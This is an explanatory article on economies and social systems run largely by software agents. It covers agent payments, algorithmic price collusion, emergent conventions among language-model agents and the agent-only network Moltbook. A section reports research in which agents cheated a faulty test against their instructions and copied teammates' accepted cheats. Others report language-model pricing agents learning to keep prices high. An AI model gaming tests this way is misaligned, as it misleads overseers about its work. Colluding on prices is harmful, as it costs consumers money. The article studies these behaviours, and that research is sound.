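# Societies run largely by autonomous software agents: legitimacy, accountability and human intervention

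## What it means for software agents to run a society

A society run by software agents is an economy or social system in which programs make most of the decisions and people mainly watch. No whole society works this way. Some smaller systems come close in some respects: programs trade with one another on stock exchanges, researchers have filled simulated towns with AI characters, and a few websites let only programs post. Proposals from 2026 would let an AI system run a company's daily business.

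The study of such systems draws on economics and computer science to explain how they behave, and on law and political philosophy to address who may run them and who is responsible for the damage they cause. Most claims about a whole society of agents are extrapolations from small cases, some only a few months old.

### Basic terms

An *agent* is software that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions, such as buying, posting or voting, without needing approval for each one. A program that chooses a flight to Lisbon, fills in the passenger's details and pays is an agent, but a chatbot that only suggests flights is not. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The term is older than computing. When a family hires an estate agent to sell its house, the family is the principal.

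*Legitimacy* is the right to make decisions that bind others. It differs from the power to make such decisions and from people's acceptance of them. Drivers will often obey a man in a reflective vest who waves them into a side street. He has power over the traffic and the drivers accept his directions, but he has no right to direct anyone unless the police or the city appointed him.

*Accountability* means that someone must explain a decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. A restaurant owner, for example, is accountable to the health inspector, who can close the kitchen. An *intervention* is a human act that pauses, changes, reverses or ends what agents are doing. When a customer reports a suspicious payment and the bank blocks the card and returns the money, the bank has intervened twice.

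People can be involved in agents' decisions to different degrees. Some approve each action. OpenAI sells personal agents called Dots inside ChatGPT, and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes one that notices a price cut on a television its user has just bought, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user agrees. Other people monitor agents and may step in, as the control-room staff of a driverless taxi company do. Approval and monitoring are both forms of *supervision*. Still others are in the *observer position*, which means they can watch a system but take no part in its ordinary decisions, like the human visitors to Moltbook, a social network for agents.

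Whether humans are in control of a system usually depends on which humans are meant, because some have more control over it than others. On a stock exchange, a trading firm's risk desk can cancel its own program's orders, while a pensioner whose fund owns the shares can only watch the price.

### Four tests

Software takes part in nearly everything a modern economy does, but that alone does little to show that agents run it. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) write in *The Agentic Economy* that an economy may be highly digital without being agentic. Four questions help to decide whether agents run a particular system: who makes most of the decisions, who sets the rules, who can stop it, and whether it would continue if people left.

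| | Stock exchange | Fleet of driverless cars | Agent-only marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes most decisions? | Trading programs, which place and cancel most orders | Software, which does nearly all the driving | Agents, which choose what to buy and from whom |
| Who sets the rules? | The exchange and its regulator | Legislators, for traffic law; the company, for streets and hours | The people who wrote the marketplace's software |
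| Who can stop it? | The exchange, by halting trade; the regulator, by order | The company, by recalling cars; the state, by withdrawing a permit | Each owner, for the owner's own agents; perhaps nobody for all of them at once |
| Would it continue if people left? | Briefly | Until the batteries ran down | Until the agents' money or computing power ran out |

Agents run all three systems if that means making most of the decisions, but none of them if it means writing the rules. The distinction matters because whoever writes the rules decides what the millions of smaller choices can add up to. A trading program may cancel an order within a thousandth of a second, but it has no vote on whether the market closes each day.

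The answers in the last row are inferences from what each system needs, since nobody has yet tested what happens when people leave one. A share is a claim on a company that people work for, so without them share prices would soon have nothing to refer to. A fleet such as Waymo's needs people to clean, charge and repair the cars.

The marketplace is the least familiar of the three and the hardest to judge. Usually one program posts a job, another does it for a fee, and a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep in common) records the payment. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a running count by a small data site, lists 413,569 such jobs on Base, a blockchain that belongs to the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Agents have paid each other about $1.0 million in total. Such a market could keep trading for a while without human involvement, because the payment software runs automatically.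 But people supply the money. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, describes repeat funding as one of the signs that developers have made automated payments part of their everyday work. An agent that gets no new funding must earn enough to cover its expenses or stop, and agents also buy their reasoning from AI companies that can cut them off.

A system can pass one test and fail the other three, and no known system passes all four. The power to stop the system is probably the most urgent test for the people affected, and also the one where a formal right and the practical ability to use it are most likely to differ.

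### The sandbox economy

The tests cover each system separately, but how much a system's behaviour affects everyone else depends on how closely it is connected to the surrounding economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, is mainly about this connection. The paper's term for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another is "sandbox economy". The plainer term is *agent economy*.

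Agent economies can be classified by their origin and their *permeability*. People may design an agent economy for a purpose, or it may arise spontaneously as agents spread. Permeability is how easily money, goods and shocks pass between the agent economy and the human one, and it ranges from a sealed economy to one with effectively no boundary. The two properties vary independently, which gives four combinations.

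An economy that researchers design and seal off from the real one is in effect a laboratory. The agents in the simulation use play money, so nobody loses any savings when the market crashes.

The paper illustrates a designed and permeable economy with a holiday booking. Two assistants want the same accommodation on the same date for two users, one of whom cares most about the beach and the other about public transport. The assistants bid in a currency made for agents. One pays the other to give way, and the one that yields keeps the payment for a request that matters more to its user. The designers control the bargaining, but it results in a real hotel booking. Tomašev and colleagues add a proposal adapted from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which every user's agent would start with the same amount of currency so that wealthy users could not simply outbid the others. They concede that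 a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly with the same sum.

An agent economy that arises spontaneously yet is sealed off from the human economy is the odd case. The paper allows that some separation may arise by itself if agents and people find it awkward to trade with each other. One can imagine agents swapping leftover computing credits that no shop or bank will accept.

The remaining combination, spontaneous and permeable, arises when personal assistants spend their users' money at ordinary shops, without anyone planning the overall result. Tomašev and colleagues observe that, in its extreme form, this is the same as agents joining the existing human economy.

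They expect this last kind for three reasons. Companies are already releasing agents in large numbers, and shared technical standards let programs from different makers exchange messages and use each other's tools, so links form without any overall plan. A completely sealed agent economy would also be useless, since its purpose is to get things done for people outside it. Finally, every firm that accepts orders from agents makes the boundary slightly more permeable, but no firm controls how permeable it becomes overall. Sealing it would require many parties to act together against their separate interests, which is the same kind of collective action problem that makes overfishing hard to stop.

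The argument is plausible, but the paper treats the conclusion as a starting assumption and offers no measurements to support it. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) has since provided some. It reports on orders that AI agents placed with merchants whose payments Forter, a fraud-prevention company, screens. An agent can buy through a protocol, which is a channel the shop has opened for agents, or through the shop's ordinary web pages, as a human customer would. The ordinary pages accounted for 15 percent of agents' orders in the week of 7 September 2026 and 80 percent in the week of 23 November, after the arrival of a popular new agent from Meta that shops this way. By then, most agents' orders did not require a separate channel.

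This may not last, because Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let people's agents deal directly with businesses' agents. Meta's finance chief expects the market to move away from agents that navigate websites as humans do. Private companies would then design more of the arrangement, but it would be hardly less permeable.

Tomašev and colleagues worry about contagion in a permeable economy. They compare it to high-frequency trading, in which programs react to prices faster than any person can, and to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse of share prices that many researchers blame on automated trading. Because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, people will often be unable to supervise them in real time, so Tomašev and colleagues want limits set beforehand. Among other measures, they suggest a separate currency for agents. If its exchange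 for ordinary money were regulated, trouble in the agents' markets would spread more slowly.

### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

Personal agents reached a large public only in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September, Meta released Muse, which browses the web, sends email and books travel for its user, in the United States and Canada. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive told investors on 21 October that more than 10 million people had set up a Muse agent and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Demand so exceeded forecasts that Meta had the payment company Stripe raise credit limits in the first week. The two companies thus lowered a small barrier between agents and the human economy because customers wanted to spend more.

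The number of accounts overstates regular use. A few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people a week gave Muse at least one instruction, according to internal data described in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

OpenAI launched Dots in September for subscribers to its Pro plan and opened them to subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. Plus users in the United States also gained Wallet, a feature that completes purchases with the user's approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Buyers who use Wallet still approve purchases, even though software does the shopping.

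Few people have gone further than that. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites survey figures showing that 54 percent of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 percent trusted it to handle transactions for them. Agents also placed few of the orders during the American sales weekend at the end of November. Stripe counted $20 million in orders by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). It had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier, so agents accounted for about $1 in every $2,000, or less if the total grew. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) attributes one order in 6,150 to agents. *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (International Business Times, 2026) gives a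 looser estimate of under 1 percent of transactions.

Much larger numbers circulate, mostly because they measure something else. Before the sales, the software company Salesforce forecast that AI would drive $75.8 billion of $357 billion in worldwide spending, about a fifth. Forter separates three quantities that headlines tend to merge: visits that an AI assistant sends to a shop, purchases in which AI played any part, and orders that an agent placed. Only the last involves delegation. On Forter's network, such orders ran at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, mainly because there were so few in 2025. Stripe's head of economic research reasonably defended the technology as three months old, and said that people who try it seem to come back.

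None of these shares is a reliable measure for an economy, because they come from individual companies or from one weekend of retail and use different definitions. In all of them, though, agents placed well under 1 percent of orders. Data beyond retail are even scarcer. Gondauri and Batiashvili explain that properly testing the effects would require comparable data on the tasks that firms delegate to AI, and no such data exist worldwide.

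Payments by agents for digital services are easier to count, because many of them pass over public blockchains. The best-known method is x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), an article in a Chinese financial technology publication, describes the steps. An agent asks an online service for something, such as an answer from a language model. The service replies with a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs and sends the money, and the service grants access. No person opens an account or approves the purchase. The money is usually USDC, a digital token that tracks the dollar, so this part of the agent economy lacks the buffer from the human economy that Tomašev and colleagues had in mind.

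By September 2026, agents had made more than 138 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis, and more than 165 million across all blockchains. The total value was a little over $50 million, or roughly 30 cents per payment, and 87 percent of payments were for ten cents or less. The largest category was payment for the use of AI models. Most of these payments were from software buying supplies from companies rather than from agents trading with one another.

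These are running totals, which don't fall when activity does. *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) reports that volume on x402 fell 93 percent in 2026, and interprets the drop as a sign that the technology has developed faster than demand. It is also unclear how many of the payers are agents. Of the 39,843 addresses that had made a payment in its records, ASPERN could match only 584 to an agent it could name. Just 446 addresses, which pay around the clock, made 87 percent of the payments, a pattern that a few hundred scripts on a timer could also produce.

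## How prices and rules form among agents without anyone choosing them

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes distinguished the actor, who speaks or acts for another, from the author, who owns those words and actions. An agreement the actor makes within his authority binds the author as if the author had made it himself. The distinction suits software well, with the agent as actor and its principal as author. American law already treats contracts made by software in much this way. The blog profhoffman quotes a uniform act, adopted in 49 states, under which two parties' programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the programs' actions or the resulting terms.

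Andrea Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, points to a gap in this scheme. When large numbers of agents bargain with each other, their bargaining produces a usual price, a usual kind of contract and a shared standard for which offers are worth answering. Nobody chooses these general terms, but later bargains have to fit them. A tenant who sends an agent to find a flat authorises one lease, but neither she nor anyone else authorises the level of rents in the city.

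No single person decides the price of bread in an ordinary market either, and few people find that alarming. Whether agents make things worse depends on the terms they reach and on whether the people affected can notice bad terms and do something about them.

### Two booksellers

The simplest example involves two programs that could not learn. In April 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. There were 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95 (Nanopolitan, *Internet Meme of the Day*, 2011). The prices of both new copies had risen by the next day.

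Eisen kept watching and worked out the cause. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), a seller called profnath set its price at 99.83 percent of its rival bordeebook's, while bordeebook charged 127 percent of profnath's price. Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath stayed just below the competition, and bordeebook may have counted on a better reputation or planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in.

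The more exact multipliers in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) are 0.9983 and 1.27059, and the listings confirm the larger one, since $2,198,177.95 divided by $1,730,045.91 is 1.270589. If each seller reprices once per round, bordeebook's price grows by a factor of 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. Suppose that it starts at $100:

| Round | Profnath | Bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
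| Start | | $100 |
| 1 | $99.83 | $126.84 |
| 2 | $126.63 | $160.89 |
| 10 | $849 | $1,078 |
| 20 | $9,148 | $11,623 |
| 30 | $98,600 | $125,300 |
| 40 | $1.06 million | $1.35 million |
| 50 | $11.5 million | $14.6 million |
| 52 | $18.4 million | $23.4 million |

The book peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Reaching that price from $100 takes ln(236,987) ÷ ln(1.2684), or almost exactly 52, rounds. The starting price hardly matters, since starting from $35.54, the price of the cheapest used copy, takes about 56.

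By the same arithmetic, ten rounds of repricing raise the higher of the two prices Eisen first saw to within a few dollars of the peak. He watched from 8 to 18 April, so the programs were repricing about once a day. At that rate, a climb from $100 to the peak would have taken about seven weeks without either seller stepping in.

The price exploded because the product of the two sellers' multipliers, which neither seller controlled, was above 1. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, both prices rise without limit if the other seller's multiplier is above about 1.0017, and fall towards zero if it is below that. The loop ended when profnath noticed. Someone was bound to notice a $23 million price on a textbook about flies, but a price 10 percent too high could have stayed up for years.

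### How programs learn not to undercut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied that less visible kind of excess in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated a market with two firms and gave each a program that used Q-learning, an old and simple method of learning by trial and error. The programs could not exchange messages and started with no information about the market or each other.

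Each program could choose among 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. It remembered both firms' prices from the previous period, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each situation it kept a score for each price, 3,375 scores in all. A period then went as follows:

1. The program looked up the current situation and chose the price with the highest score, or sometimes a random price. Random choices were the norm at first and gradually died out.
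2. Simulated customers bought, and each program received its profit.
3. The program revised the score of the price it had just used: new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation). Here α is the weight of new experience, 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ is the value of next period's money relative to this period's, 0.95.
4. The cycle repeated until neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods.

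High prices come from the last term in the formula. A program that undercuts its rival takes customers and immediately earns more. But its low price becomes part of the next situation, and if the rival has learned to respond with low prices, the best score available there is poor. The score for undercutting then falls until it is below the score for keeping the price unchanged. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, a 2026 paper, adds that this cannot happen while the rival is still choosing at random, because such a rival doesn't punish undercutting, so the pattern has to form as the random trials become less frequent.

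Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. They measured profit on a scale where 0 is the profit of competing firms and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel. The programs averaged between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of settings. In the setting they examined most closely, the average was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

To test whether prices were high only because the programs had learned badly, the researchers forced one program in each trained pair to cut its price for a single period. In a typical case, both had been charging 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to make, and the other program responded to the cut by dropping its own price to about 1.54. Most of these price wars ended within five to seven periods. The program that made the cut earned 3 to 4 percent less profit over time, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.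 When the researchers made the programs give less weight to future profits, by lowering δ to 0.35, the profit measure fell from above 0.8 to 0.16. This drop would be expected if the threat of punishment had been keeping prices high.

People in a cartel that behaved like this would normally have communicated first, and competition law focuses on that communication. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that high prices reached without communication are generally lawful, and that American cases on pricing software have so far concerned agreements between people. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to implement the agreement. The paper also describes how Q-learning programs can get stuck at high prices without a punishment scheme, so a regulator who tested only for punishment would miss some cases.

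The practical weakness of the 2020 experiment is how long the programs took to learn. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that more advanced algorithms learned to collude far faster in some runs, but no shop would pay for a long training period with random prices.

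### The same market with language models

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can set prices without a training period in the market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested them in almost the same simulated market. Each firm's agent was a copy of GPT-4, told in everyday language to maximise long-run profit. In every period, the agent received past prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 periods, wrote down plans for its next turn, and set a price. It was not told that its competitor was a program, and its instructions did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

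Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods. How far they rose depended on a few lines of the agents' instructions. One version repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to experiment and reminded it that a lower price usually sells more. In 21 runs of each version, the first produced much higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and joint profits close to the monopoly maximum. Agents without the reminder also answered, when asked directly, that undercutting sells more, so the reminder gave them no new information. A shop owner could write either version without intending to fix prices.

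To find out why the agents held back, Fish and colleagues searched the plans they had written. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then reset past runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. The agent set substantially higher prices than in the original run. This shows that such sentences can raise prices, but they are probably only part of the explanation, since fewer than 3 in every 1,000 sentences mentioned a price war.

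The high prices found with GPT-4, now an old model, also appeared in a repeat with GPT-5.2 and in markets where the two firms used different algorithms. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. Daniel Glad, an American antitrust official, has warned companies that saying "the model did it" does not make them compliant.

### Conventions

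Agents can also develop rules unrelated to money. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; later published in *Science Advances*) tested groups of 24 language-model agents in a naming game. In each round, the software paired two agents at random, and each picked a name from a list of ten letters. If the names matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent had a memory of its last five encounters but no information that it belonged to a group.

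Every group ended up using a single name. With three of the four models tested, this took about 15 rounds, and groups of 200 took about as long. In this respect, the agents behaved much as people do in the same game. But groups settled on some names far more often than others, and the agents' initial preferences did not always explain why.

A version with only two names, Q and M, lets researchers trace where the preference came from. Without any memories, agents running on the model Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time, statistically the same as a coin toss. They chose M an average of 48.7 percent of the time on their second turn and 56.3 percent on their third, as they began to favor M.

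The bias came from how agents reacted to mixed experiences. An agent that had failed twice, first playing M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next in 85 percent of cases. An agent with the same failures in reverse order chose Q in only 45 percent. Testing an agent with no history would not reveal this bias. Once M was slightly ahead, more agents had successful rounds with it, and they rarely abandoned a name that had just worked.

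Agents could also abandon an established name. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the losing name and counted how many it took to convert the rest. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 percent of the group, depending on the model and on which name was established. A company that inspected its agents one by one would therefore learn little about which conventions they would adopt together, or how easily an outsider could change those conventions with a few agents that never switch.

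The agents in this experiment chose letters of the alphabet, so nobody is worse off if a group settles on M. All agents in a group ran on the same model. The result matters for choices where the options look equal to the agents but affect people differently, such as which delivery terms count as standard.

### When a broken rule becomes the custom

The naming game started without a rule, but Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that had a written rule and drifted away from it. Reward hacking means passing by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid set programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

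When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared file that showed each member's previous work, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it had not. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Agents may treat the label as permission, or they may copy the file because it gives them a method that passes. Both explanations are probably partly right. When Vaid showed agents the same cheat with an added line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. The label therefore mattered, but copying remained common even after the reversal. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read all the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw the rejected work still cheated.

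Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent had orders to cheat in every round, and no work carried a label. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for agents with none. However, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a new problem, so the custom of cheating did not carry over to another task in these networks.

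Honest agents could limit cheating by posting warnings that named the faulty test and the rule. With these warnings, cheating in the networks rose no higher than 12 percent. In small teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the shared file had marked a cheat as accepted. In that case, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

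The choice of model mattered more than any of this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The networks used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the figures describe how cheating spreads among susceptible agents rather than how often it starts. Even so, every agent had the written rule in its instructions throughout, and many gave more weight to the record of what had passed.

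### Better and worse agents

Terms that nobody chose affect people unequally. For a week in December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models trade for 69 of its employees, who offered possessions such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. After a short interview with its owner, each agent wrote listings, made offers and haggled in the office messaging system without asking the owner to approve individual deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal*. The employees then exchanged the goods, and one received a snowboard that they already owned, according to Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*.

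ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that Anthropic ran four versions of the market, one of which decided the real exchanges. In two of them, each participant's agent was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The participants did not know this. Those with the better model earned more as sellers and paid less as buyers. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 when the stronger model was the seller's agent and $38 when the weaker one was.

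In a survey afterwards, the people with the weaker agent had not noticed their disadvantage, and they rated the fairness of their deals about the same as everyone else did. They had no way to notice, because a seller who gets $38 for a broken bike cannot see the run in which it sold for $65. A shop customer can ask a friend what she paid for the same item, but when agents negotiate each price separately, there may be no common price to ask about.

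The participants were colleagues at one AI company, the sums were small, and the two bike prices are a single example rather than an average. The direction of the effect is still hard to doubt, since the models were assigned at random. It also supports the concern of Tomašev and colleagues that better agents would still come out ahead if budgets were equal.

A seller's way of writing can also be a disadvantage. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to choose between a human-written and a machine-written description of the same item, for 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The models mostly chose the machine-written version. To check whether it was simply better, the researchers gave people the same choice. For products described by GPT-4, the models chose the machine's text 89 percent of the time, while people chose it 36 percent of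 the time. The gap was narrower for papers (78 against 61 percent) and films (70 against 58 percent).

The human comparison group had only 13 people, and the models are now several generations old. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that nobody told the models who had written each text, so it is unclear whether they favoured text because a machine wrote it. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed 21,828 of the original choices to test whether each model preferred its own prose. The estimated preference was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, in a design that would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points. The re-analysis supports the main result but narrows its meaning to a taste shared by models from different companies.

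If buyers' agents pass over descriptions that people write, someone selling a used sofa has to let a model write hers, whatever the reason for the agents' preference. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of this a "gate tax". Paying it would be a condition of entering the market that no legislature or company had imposed.

### From the laboratory to open markets

Most of these results come from small, simple simulations, and there are good reasons to expect weaker effects in real markets. Real markets have more sellers, and the profit measure in the experiments of Calvano and colleagues fell with each firm they added. Demand also varies, but this mattered less, as large random swings lowered the measure only from 0.85 to 0.70. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) raises two harder problems. In one experiment, collusion broke down when programs moved to a different market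 from the one they had trained in, and there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices at all. Both objections apply somewhat less to language models, since they come already trained and firms have begun to use them.

Evidence from actual markets is limited but consistent with this. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cites a study of German petrol stations whose margins rose by 9 to 28 percent after they adopted pricing software. According to *Learning to Charge More*, the increase appeared only in places with more than one station. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better, a lone station should have benefited too, so the difference suggests that competition between the programs had weakened. Nobody outside the firms can see the software or whether people had set it up to follow rivals' prices.

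Nobody has yet measured conventions or copied cheating in an open market of agents with different owners. One reason to expect strong effects there is that the agents may all react alike. Baronchelli warns that a market with millions of participants can behave as if it had only a handful if they think the same way, and he mentions the Flash Crash of 2010 as an example of how fast such a market can move. His evidence that models are similar comes partly from a 2025 study known as "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that much of the similarity arises because answers to the same question resemble one another anyway. Some similarity remained after they accounted for this, and changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied.

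There is also a serious case for agents. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that much of how firms and markets are organised comes from the cost of finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side delivers. Agents can do most of this for very little, which can make small trades worthwhile. The average deal in Project Deal was worth about $22, too little for most people to spend an afternoon haggling over, and one sale was a bag of ping-pong balls that would otherwise have gone unsold. Participants liked the service enough that some would have paid for it.

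Shopping agents could even counteract the high prices by making search easier. An agent that checks 200 shops instead of three brings more sellers into competition, and collusion weakens as the number of sellers grows. Sellers automated first, so buyers need this help more, in part to catch up. In a 2015 sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which Calvano and colleagues cite, more than a third of the sellers already set prices by software. By contrast, agents placed well under 1 percent of retail orders even in late 2026.

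How much shoppers gain depends on how their agents choose. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a study in which platforms and sellers each learned, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of shopping agents, leaving consumers worse off. An agent that compares 200 offers has searched widely, but if it then picks the one with the most machine-like description, the seller has in effect made the choice.

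## Moltbook, a social network where people may only watch

Moltbook is a public website where software agents talk to one another. It opened on 28 January 2026 with a slogan that humans were "welcome to observe", and it is probably the best-documented case of people in the observer position. Unlike the agents in the naming game, those on Moltbook belong to thousands of different owners, and no researcher controls what they do.

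The site copies the layout of the discussion forum Reddit. Agents can post, comment, vote posts up or down, exchange private messages and create communities called "submolts". People can read the public posts, but the site gives them no way to post or vote under their own names. They may still direct the agents that do, and Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026) allowed humans to "observe and manage their agents" from the start.

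Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) describe how one joins:

1. The owner installs Moltbook's "skill", a text file that explains to the agent how to use the site.
2. The agent registers with a single automated request.
3. The owner confirms the registration by email and with a post on the social network X.
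4. The agent adds Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a timer that wakes it at intervals. Each time, it downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it: look at the feed, perhaps comment, perhaps post.

After that, the agent can post for weeks without anyone approving a word.

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built Moltbook in a few days with his agent, Clawd Clawderberg, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Meta confirmed on 10 March that it was buying the site. Fortune (2026) reports that the price was not made public. Meta also hired Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr. The newsletter FutureParty expected Meta to keep the site open only for a limited time, but researchers were still collecting new posts at the end of July.

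### Many posts, little conversation

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, by the economist David Holtz (2026), covers the site's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Nearly every post got a comment, and half of the first comments arrived within 24 seconds. But 93.5 percent of comments got no reply, and about a third of all messages were exact copies of others. When one agent had replied to another, the second had also replied to the first in about 20 percent of cases, compared with 30 to 70 percent on some human networks.

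Longer studies found even less conversation. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March. About 60 percent of posts received no comments, and 91 percent of authors whose posts did receive comments never joined the discussion. Only 3.3 percent of links between agents ran both ways. The studies did not all count replies in the same way, so the drop from 20 percent may partly reflect the method. Community names were also a poor guide to content, and the chess community covered a wide range of subjects other than chess.

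Because a new website might need time to develop, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, compared Moltbook's first six months with six months in 2008, when Reddit had just let users create communities. Moltbook had more posts and more active accounts, but its agents mostly broadcast to one another rather than answering back as Reddit's users did. Over time, the posts in Moltbook's communities also became less related to the communities' names.

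Other statistics look more like those of human social networks. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that a few agents and posts attract most of the activity and that interest in a post fades much as it does among people. Holtz warns against reading too much into such patterns, since they also arise in non-social networks.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied whether interacting with other agents changed an agent's behaviour. Their data covered roughly the site's first three weeks, when it had over two million registered agents. The average content of a day's posts soon stabilised, but individual agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. No agent stayed influential for long, and the population had no shared memory of which agents had been influential.

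### Complaints about a flood of tokens

The main evidence for a richer social life comes from *MoltNet*, in which Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,335 agents from 27 January to 28 February. They grouped similar posts within each of 189 larger communities, then used a language model to assess whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear norm. They found at least one group that did in 130 of the communities.

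"Norm" here means something weaker than a convention in the naming game. Posts on Moltbook may look alike only because the agents run on the same models, follow the same instructions or copy the same template. More than half of the posts in the data were short pieces of code for creating a token called mbc-20, and groups of these posts also counted as norms.

The token also tested enforcement. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 mbc-20 posts, 96 percent of that day's total. Some appeared in communities devoted to other subjects. In those and similar communities, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the token in ordinary language, and classed 305 of them as complaints. One agent objected that its feed was "90% JSON blobs", meaning blocks of code.

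Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that agents enforced norms. The two results are compatible if enforcement means more than objecting. There was about one complaint for every 2,000 token posts, and nothing suggests that the complaints had consequences. Agents could also sanction comments by downvoting them, but they cast only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments.

The site's operator instead tried a rule, telling agents on 14 February not to promote cryptocurrency in the largest community. The number of such posts there fell by 83 percent, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent because overall posting was also declining. Part of the drop would therefore probably have happened without the rule.

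### The people behind the agents

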